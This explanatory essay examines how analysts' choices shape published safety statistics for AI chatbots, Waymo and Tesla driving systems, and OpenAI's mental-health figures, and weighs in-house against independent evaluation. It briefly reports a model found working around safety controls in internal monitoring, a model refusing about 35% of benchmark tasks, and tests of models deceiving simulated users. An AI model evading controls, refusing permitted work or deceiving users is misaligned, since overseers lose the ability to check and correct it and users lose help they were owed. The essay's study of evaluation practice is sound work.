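# Independence of analysts who compute safety statistics for AI developers

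## How a safety statistic is made and where the analyst's choices enter

Should the company that built an AI system compute the number people use to judge its safety, or should somebody else? AI developers regularly publish such numbers. One reports the share of harmful requests that its chatbot refused, and another reports the crashes per million miles of its driverless cars. A headline safety statistic is a single published number that a developer or anyone else uses to sum up how safe or capable a system is. An analyst calculates it from raw data, meaning the individual conversations, crashes, test runs or survey answers, which few readers of the number ever see.

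The person who computes or reports the number is usually an in-house analyst, meaning someone the developer employs. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's December 2026 news report, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The alternative is an outside evaluator, a person or body not employed by the developer that measures its systems or checks its numbers.

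Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 contains a typical headline statistic. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in this one in-house. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API, which programmers use, with no standing instructions to the model, and 99.53% on the consumer website claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions. The previous release, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34% and 98.54%, so the new model did worse than the old one in the first setting and better in the second. Anthropic published the results for both settings, and both are correct. A company that wanted to publish only one would have to choose between them, and an analyst makes many other choices before that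 point.

### From raw data to headline

The analyst begins by deciding what counts as an event. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe software they built that records every measurement choice in a written specification. They used it to test how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided deceiving a simulated user in 120 conversations. "Deception" might mean stating a falsehood, leaving a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. The team settled on ten criteria and counted a conversation as a failure if it did not meet every criterion that applied to it; 82% of conversations passed. The team then changed only the amount of evidence the grader needed before marking a failure. The pass rate was about 80% when any plausible sign of deception was enough and more than 90% when the evidence had to be unambiguous.

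The number of criteria also affects the measured failure rate, even if the system's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a grader wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, and the errors are independent. A conversation to which k criteria apply then fails by mistake with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. With a 1% error rate and ten criteria, that is about 9.6%. An analyst who splits one broad criterion into several narrow ones can therefore make a system look less safe without meaning to.

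The choice of cut-off score can distort a statistic even more. *Position* (2026), a paper on weak evidence in research on misbehaving models, describes a model trained on a legal dataset. A grader scored the model's answers for good behaviour, and answers that scored below a cut-off of 30 counted as misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned, and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. When the researchers instead averaged the possible scores for each answer, weighted by the probability the grader gave each score, few results were exactly 30 and the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

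Analysts also leave some records out of the count. Fogliato and colleagues' audit excluded conversations to which no criterion applied. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of six models on four safety tests, collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112. In most of the excluded records, the wrong model had answered or the wrong question had been sent. Another 625 were empty answers. If an answer contained text but the scoring program could not read it, the study kept it and counted it as wrong.

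For one model, the rule for handling unreadable answers determined the direction of a result. Gringras compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro answering directly with the same model inside ReAct, a set-up in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. On the multiple-choice tests, 1.0% of answers were unreadable in the direct condition and 3.4% under ReAct. ReAct lowered measured safety by 1.6 percentage points when those answers were counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

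Sometimes the gap in the data is much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators who ran Claude Fable 5 on a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam. The model refused about 35% of the tasks, and another Anthropic model took over partway, which raises the question of whether the pair's score counts as a score for Fable 5. The evaluators compared both ways, once on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and once on those that the other model took over.

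The analyst then divides the remaining count by a total, the denominator, which may be prompts, conversations, weekly users or miles driven. If an analyst adds a thousand requests that no current model would mishandle, the rate of unsafe answers falls even though the model is no safer. The rate also depends on the unit counted. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, iAfrica reports. The rate per single attack would be lower, and a developer could truthfully quote that figure instead.

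A test's denominator also differs from the one the public cares about. Fogliato and colleagues stress that their rate describes the conversations their test design generated. More of the same conversations would make that estimate more precise, but an estimate for real users would still need a separate argument linking the test to actual traffic.

### Who or what grades

Each answer has to be graded, and for free-text answers the default grader is now another AI model. The choice of that model can affect the result more than anything else. Fogliato and colleagues gave the same 120 GPT-5.5 conversations to three AI graders. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them, GPT-5.5 itself 82% and xAI's Grok 4.3 95%. They then ran the test on all three models, with all three as graders. GPT-5.5 as grader put GPT-5.5 first, at 82% against 64% for Opus and 50% for Grok. Opus as grader put Opus first, at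 97% against 80% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for Grok. Graders scoring their own answers too generously cannot fully explain these results, since Grok passed nearly everything and ranked Opus slightly above itself. Still, readers should know when a developer grades its model with its own model, because that choice is consequential.

Two graders can also reach nearly the same total for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus differed by two points overall, yet they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the refereeing methods of wargames to AI grading, reports the same pattern: a panel of judges changed 40 rulings, but the number of passes moved by only 8. A stable overall rate is therefore poor evidence that the individual grades are sound. The usual remedy is to have people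 re-mark a representative sample of the AI grader's decisions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes, calls for this.

The last two choices are what to compare the figure with and what to publish. Anthropic notes that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests, so a reader who compares two cards may be looking at results from different versions of the tests. Small gaps between models may also be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a statistics library, re-analysed one public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

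An analyst who has enough defensible ways to analyse the data will usually find some that give conflicting results. Gringras listed 29 points at which an analyst could reasonably choose differently, and tested 384 combinations of choices at nine of them as an exploratory check. In one of the study's set-ups, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. The main analysis found that this lowered measured safety slightly, by 0.8 points, but in 74.2% of the 384 combinations it significantly raised measured safety.

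### One test, six rates

In a hypothetical test, an analyst sends a model 2,000 prompts, and 100 of the runs fail without producing an answer. Graders read the other 1,900 answers and mark 60 as unsafe, noting that 25 of those are borderline. The analyst must then decide how to treat the borderline answers and the failed runs.

| | Failed runs left out | Failed runs counted as safe | Failed runs counted as unsafe |
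|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline answers count as unsafe | 60/1,900 = 3.2% | 60/2,000 = 3.0% | 160/2,000 = 8.0% |
| Borderline answers count as safe | 35/1,900 = 1.8% | 35/2,000 = 1.75% | 135/2,000 = 6.75% |

One could reasonably defend 1.75% by arguing that only clear violations should count against a model and that a run with no answer harmed nobody. One could also defend 3.2% by arguing that the rate should cover only the answers graders read, with doubtful ones counted as violations. The 8.0% figure is a ceiling and is probably too high as a best guess, but nobody knows what the 100 missing answers would have contained. If those runs failed because the model was writing something very long and elaborate, the missing answers might well be worse than average, and a cautious regulator could insist on the ceiling.

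Chance also affects the count, because another 2,000 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a sampling interval. For 60 unsafe answers out of 1,900, the observed rate p is 0.0316 and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0316 × 0.9684/1,900), or about 0.0040. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p, from about 2.4% to 3.9%. If the analyst repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the model's long-run rate.

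That interval is about 1.6 points wide. The defensible choices give rates from 1.75% to 8.0%, both outside the interval. That spread of 6.25 points is roughly four times the interval's width, and a larger test would not reduce it. With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 2.9% and 3.4%, but the six cells of the table would not change. If the developer's previous model had a published rate of 4%, the new model's rate could be reported as less than half of that or as double it, unless someone applied a single rule to both models.

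Sampling intervals are still worth having. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued for treating every AI test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Most published scores had no interval then, and two years later *evalci* found that intervals were still often missing. But an interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their own intervals leave out grader error and the way the team drew up its criteria.

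Nothing in the table is false. An analyst who wants to report 1.75% can do so without inventing data, and may sincerely believe that each step is justified. One defence is an analysis plan, written before anyone sees the results, that sets out how the analyst will treat the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice and recommends that evaluators review and approve their experiments before setting up the model. Gringras calls such plans virtually non-existent in AI safety testing. An analyst can still depart from the plan, and sometimes has to. Gringras replaced one set of questions in the original plan after discovering that they did not test a safety property. With the plan on record, readers can see the change and judge the reason for it.

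The other defence is re-analysis, in which other people recompute a published result from the same raw data. With the 2,000 records, they can fill in all six cells in a few minutes, but they cannot work out the other five from the headline figure alone.

### Five parts of independence

An analyst's independence depends on at least five things: who employs the analyst, who pays for the work, who holds the raw data, who chooses the question and who decides on publication. An analyst can be independent of the developer in some of these respects but not others.

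*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their equipment. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue the work over time. Much of the paper is about the difference between designing a test and controlling the resources needed to run it. In a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. The paper also reports that, across twelve African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, data,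 money or model access behind it never had more than partial independence.

Holding the test questions gives an evaluator limited leverage. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a set of reasoning puzzles private so that no developer can train on them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention terms would have exposed the puzzles, which left the public without a score.

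Different parties may also pay for an evaluation, publish it and do the rest of the work. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their findings, iAfrica reports. It also built a set of new tests with the chip maker Nvidia, whose open model did worst on prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 as well, and Anthropic published those results in its system card. One evaluator can therefore have several different relationships with developers within a few months, so readers have to check the arrangement behind each piece of work.

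Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. Redaction, a milder form, is the removal of passages before publication, usually at the developer's request. Both can have honest reasons, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* sensibly argues that a company should be free to challenge errors and point out security risks, but that a dispute over wording should not suppress a finding. This distinction is hard to enforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders who get non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

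### The case for in-house analysts, and the case against

In-house analysts know which test broke last month, which grader is too lenient and why 100 runs failed. This knowledge matters because many errors are visible only to someone who reads the records. Gringras read the answers next to their scores and found that a faulty text-matching rule in the scoring program had caused the entire 48-point gap on one test. An outsider who received only the scores would have reported the gap as a real result.

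Internal analysts also have access that a developer seldom gives to anyone else. Anthropic reports that when it monitored the model's use inside the company, it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Nobody without access to those internal logs could compute that rate. Internal analysts can also act sooner. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that testing during training lets a company find and repair a weakness before release. An outsider who arrives in the final weeks can do little more than describe it. Developers would divide the work along these lines. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, assigns risk assessment to internal teams and asks outsiders to confirm claims, bring independent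 methods and fill gaps in expertise.

An in-house analyst has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or personal stake that could sway their judgement. They draw a salary from the developer, often own its shares, and depend on its managers for promotion. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objects in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that this arrangement has a poor record in other industries.

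The stake can do harm even when the analyst is honest. An analyst who gets 8.0% will naturally go back to the failed runs, find a fair argument for leaving them out and arrive at 3.2%, while one who gets 1.75% has much less reason to look. Each correction may be right, but the published figures will still be skewed toward welcome results because only unwelcome ones get a second look. Managers can also ask for a better number, and surveys of statisticians in medicine suggest that such requests are not rare.

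In-house analysts sometimes choose the stricter rule. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and says that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but contained too much practical detail. This counts in the company's favour, but only the company holds the transcripts, so a sceptical reader cannot check the claim.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, and an evaluator who depends on public attention has a reason to be alarming. In-house analysts' strengths come mostly from access to the raw data, while the objection to them is mostly about who pays them and who can stop them from publishing. A developer could therefore, in principle, give outsiders the same access without the same control over them. The boldest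 version of this is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's offices and systems with access close to an employee's. A developer could also have its own staff compute the statistics and give others the raw data to re-analyze. Either arrangement requires the developer to give up some confidentiality or some control over what is said about it, and a developer with good numbers has less to lose by accepting.

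## Crash rates of driverless cars at Waymo and Tesla

Crashes are easier to count than a chatbot's harmful answers because they cause visible damage and often lead to a police report or an insurance claim. In the United States, a company may also have to report crashes involving its automated cars to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Outsiders can therefore compare a car company's figures with other records, which they can rarely do with a language model's refusal rate.

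Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It calculates that over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla claims that cars using FSD go about seven times farther between major collisions than the average American car. Each company's own staff made these calculations.

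### What the regulator collects

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. At first, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions one report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports. Operators must still report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

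The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA's database lacks the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other operators release very limited figures or none. NHTSA also does not require anyone to verify the safety statistics that companies advertise, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The agency regards the order as an early warning system for defects and did not design it for comparing companies.

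### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo's analysts start with the crashes the company has reported to NHTSA. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or it was legally parked, because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles. They sort the rest by severity: any injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. They request the police reports for serious injuries. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and include injuries to people in the Waymo, in other cars or on foot.

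The human benchmark comes from state police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The analysts include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo that collides with somebody else's car adds one vehicle to Waymo's count, so comparing that count with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

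Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for neighbourhood. Suppose that human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. Waymo does this calculation for small map squares, weighting the human crash rate in each square by Waymo's mileage there. The adjustment is sensible, since a taxi company drives where its customers are, but it can change the benchmark a lot.

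The last correction accounts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of all injury crashes. Each reported crash therefore counts as 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47, crashes. Waymo applies this correction only to the benchmark for injuries of any severity, because nobody has a comparable estimate for the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks.

The results for injury crashes, per million miles, are as follows.

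| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of less than two between cities, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. Most of the gap between the 65% reduction in Los Angeles and the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human benchmark, which is the first thing a sceptic should check. But even against Phoenix's benchmark, the lowest of the five, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 66% lower.

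The under-reporting correction matters more for the count of crashes avoided. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had escaped injury. It got 841 by subtracting 183 actual injury crashes from roughly 1,024 expected ones. Without the correction, the expected number would be about 696, the difference about 513 and the reduction 74%. Some correction is surely right, because Waymo has to report injuries that an ordinary driver might not. But the 32% under-reporting rate is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit particular cities and that an interval for it is hard to compute. Almost two fifths of the 841 depends on that estimate, so "unequivocal" is a strong word for the total.

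Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a similar result that needs no such correction. It also helps answer the objection that driverless cars have fewer injuries because they carry fewer people, and sometimes none, since a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### How much a few serious crashes can show

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo, injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, and those involving pedestrians were 92% below. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

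That last figure rested on very few crashes. At the current benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance, so an 85% reduction means about two for Waymo. The usual sampling interval works badly for such small counts, so statisticians use an exact one based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Its lower limit is the average at which two or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the average at which two or fewer would have that chance. For two crashes, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing them by the 12 crashes expected of human drivers gives a rate between 2% and 60% of the human one, or a reduction of 40% to 98%.

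By June 2026 Waymo had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 95%, which implies three crashes against about 58 expected. The exact 95% confidence limits for a count of three are 0.62 and 8.77, which give a reduction of between 85% and 99%. For injuries of any severity, 183 crashes against 1,024 expected give a reduction of between 79% and 85%. These intervals treat the benchmark as known. Waymo argues that allowing for uncertainty in the benchmark would make almost no difference, because human drivers cover billions of miles in its cities. That is true of chance variation, but not of errors in the adjustments for neighbourhood or under-reporting.

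Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven enough miles for a difference to be detectable. It also pools the miles driven by successive software versions, so the 82% is for the service's whole history and can't be used to tell whether the latest release is better or worse.

Insurance claims are a useful second record, because a claim exists only if somebody asks for money. The insurer Swiss Re has studied Waymo's liability claims twice, in collaboration with the company. In the earlier study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The later study covered more than 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The earlier study found no injury claims because its sample was small, and some appeared with more driving. The later study also compared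 Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of its advantage. The earlier paper shares three authors with Waymo's own crash studies, so this research provides a separate source of data more than an independent analysis.

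### What outsiders found when they checked Waymo

Waymo lets anyone download its mileage by city, the NHTSA report number and severity category of each crash, the benchmark comparisons, and the human and Waymo mileage in each map square. Outsiders can use these files to repeat the comparisons or redo them with different assumptions.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, built their own comparison. They took 1,692 NHTSA records on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and discarded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, answering "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. By this measure, driverless Waymos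 had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82%, but the two measure different things because the 68% includes crashes that hurt nobody. It is good evidence because Teoh and colleagues avoided the two adjustments a sceptic would most suspect. They compared Waymo with whole urban areas, without weighting by neighbourhood, and replaced the 32% correction with their own reading of each incident. They admit that this reading is subjective and consider the method unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

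Teoh and Kidd depended on Waymo for the mileage because no other source had it. They also helped to write *RAVE checklist* with John Scanlon, who works at Waymo, and other colleagues. Waymo designed its analysis to follow the practices recommended in that paper. None of this makes the 68% wrong, but a critic could fairly ask for a check by people who did not help to write the checklist.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by examining what share of crashes belongs to each type, for every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, their share of the total should shrink, and the study's results agree with Waymo's on this. But shares can't show whether total crashes per mile rose or fell.

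Critics object most to the choice of comparison. The transport writer David Zipper, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, old cars and teenagers, and it does not adjust for time of day. A customer choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would rather know how Waymo compares with sober professional drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its service changes current road safety, and that no public source gives mileage and crashes across a range of severities for taxi or ride-hail drivers. Such data is scarce. When *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, it took part of its human data from the website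 of Cruise, one of the driverless companies under study.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has published safety statistics since 2018, at first for Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system meant mainly for highways. Tesla reported miles per crash, the inverse of Waymo's measure. In the third quarter of 2018, according to InsideEVs, Tesla drivers averaged 3.35 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.92 million without it, compared with a national average of 481,000. By the first quarter of 2025, the figures were 7.44 million with Autopilot and 1.51 million without it.

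Electrek (2025) lists the standard objections. Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, and did not disclose how many crashes or miles its averages were based on. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the national figure covered all kinds of roads. Tesla owners also tend to be richer than average and to drive newer cars, both of which are associated with fewer crashes.

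The mix of roads alone can make FSD appear safer than manual driving. Tesla later published 2025 mileage by type of road. In North America, 63.1% of miles driven with FSD were on highways, compared with 45.7% of miles driven without it in Teslas with modern safety features. Suppose that other roads have three times as many crashes per mile as highways and that FSD has no effect on the crash rate on either type of road. If the highway crash rate is set to 1, the overall rate would be 0.457 + 0.543 × 3 = 2.086 for manual driving and 0.631 + 0.369 × 3 = 1.738 for FSD. FSD would appear 17% safer only because of where people used it, and a system used only on highways would appear 52% safer.

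In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison, reported FSD separately, and distinguished between major and minor collisions. The Verge Today reports that drivers using FSD went about 5.1 million miles between major collisions. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, thought FSD seemed to be doing fairly well on the surface, but added, "I put very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions." Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that none of the headline claims stood up to scrutiny.

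The most consequential flaw, which Reuters (2026) found, is that Tesla counts its own crashes if an airbag deploys but takes its American average from federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many towed cars have airbags that did not deploy. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid an earlier Tesla comparison that combined FSD and Autopilot and had led to a claim that they were ten times safer. When he used airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell to about three times. Two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti warned that even this result did not mean FSD was three times safer than an average driver, because other flaws remained.

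The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so the comparison credits FSD with the benefits of automatic braking and other equipment that most new cars have. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of one major collision per 660,000 miles for the national average and one per 2.2 million miles for people driving newer Teslas themselves. Even with FSD switched off, those drivers' collision rate was less than a third of the national average, which gives an idea of how much the difference in vehicle age matters.

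Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD puts a car in danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count it. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, a limitation Tesla acknowledges in general terms. And because a human supervises FSD, the statistic measures the system and an attentive driver together, so it leaves out crashes that FSD would have caused if the driver hadn't intervened.

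Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions, but it argues on its website that, of the federal databases, the one on towed vehicles comes closest to its own definition of a major collision. Another consists largely of crashes with minor damage, and a third covers only deaths. Tesla concedes that differences in reporting could push the national average up or down. It considers the best comparison to be between Teslas with and without FSD, which share the same equipment for recording crashes, and says the benefit there is "clear and undeniable". Tesla's argument about the databases explains which one it chose, but not why it used the total for all towed-vehicle crashes when, as Reuters points out, the same data identify those in which an airbag deployed.

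Tesla has published a better comparison in support of its application for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features, separately for each type of road. FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, which means cars travelled 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between them. That is a good result if it holds up, but well short of the seven times in Tesla's advertising. The dashboard also lists factors the analysts could not control for, including weather, traffic, time of day and the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and if they avoid it in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the manual miles will include more of the hard driving. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not as proof that FSD caused the reduction, but it omits this caveat from its claim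 to customers.

Tesla's staff also measured progress by the number of miles between driver interventions. Reuters reports that two large screens in a Utah office displayed this number to the workers who label video for training. One of them recalled that it went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. This measure would count the near misses that crash statistics leave out, although drivers may also intervene when there is no danger.

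### Robotaxis and withheld details

Tesla launched its taxi service, Robotaxi, in Austin in June 2025, at first with employees on board to monitor safety. These cars count as automated vehicles, so NHTSA's database covers their crashes. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, two of which involved minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

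Outsiders had to estimate how many miles Robotaxi had driven. Fortune (2026) put the figure at about 800,000, or one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared this with the 229,000 miles between minor collisions that Tesla reports for an average driver. On that basis, Robotaxi was crashing four times as often. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the exact confidence interval for 14 crashes runs from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. But the comparison has the same kind of fault as Tesla's own, because a crash that Tesla must report to NHTSA may be milder than what Tesla calls a minor collision, and Tesla derived its figure for minor collisions from its own fleet. The fourfold estimate justifies asking for better data but is too weak to settle how safe the service is.

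For months outsiders could not examine the 14 crashes individually, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions as confidential business information. The descriptions became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in at least two cases a remote human operator was driving the car when it crashed, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade. In others a Robotaxi clipped another vehicle's mirror. Redaction can hurt the company that requests it, since anyone who had blamed the software for every crash would have been wrong about at least two and might have judged it too harshly.

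Tesla continues to withhold details of crashes involving FSD and its other driver-assistance systems. The senators describe it as the only company that regularly does so, and they asked NHTSA why it accepts the redactions when it has the power to reject them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September 2026 on two deaths in crashes where Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public reports. The Dutch authorities' file on the system's approval is also sealed, so their review of Tesla's evidence is no easier to inspect.

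Waymo and Tesla both have in-house teams compute their safety statistics, and both have a commercial interest in the results, but outsiders can check Waymo's statistics more fully. A critic of Waymo can remove the 32% correction, reweight the neighbourhoods or reread the crash reports, and get a different result. Benedetti could use better data for the American half of Tesla's comparison, but had no crash-level records to recompute the Tesla half. Every outside estimate of Waymo's crash rate still relies on mileage that the company measures itself and could stop publishing. The senators asked NHTSA to require all companies to report their mileage and the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

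## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in mental distress

Unlike a car crash, a distressed user's conversation with a chatbot is usually recorded only on the developer's servers. So only OpenAI can estimate how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using its chatbot, ChatGPT. It published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025.

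OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy). It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. For the last group, OpenAI is concerned about emotional reliance, which it describes as attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

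ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with signs of unhealthy attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million. These are possible signs in text, not diagnoses, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

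OpenAI also estimated the share of messages with such signs, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. Its suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

### The claimed improvements

OpenAI also claimed in the post that a recent update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had made answers that fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less common. It measured the change using live traffic, clinicians' ratings and tests graded by an AI model.

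| | Fewer poor answers in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer poor answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | AI-graded pass rate, August's GPT-5 to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic results matter most to users, but OpenAI gave only the reductions, not the rates. A fall in poor answers from 10% of all answers to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many poor answers.

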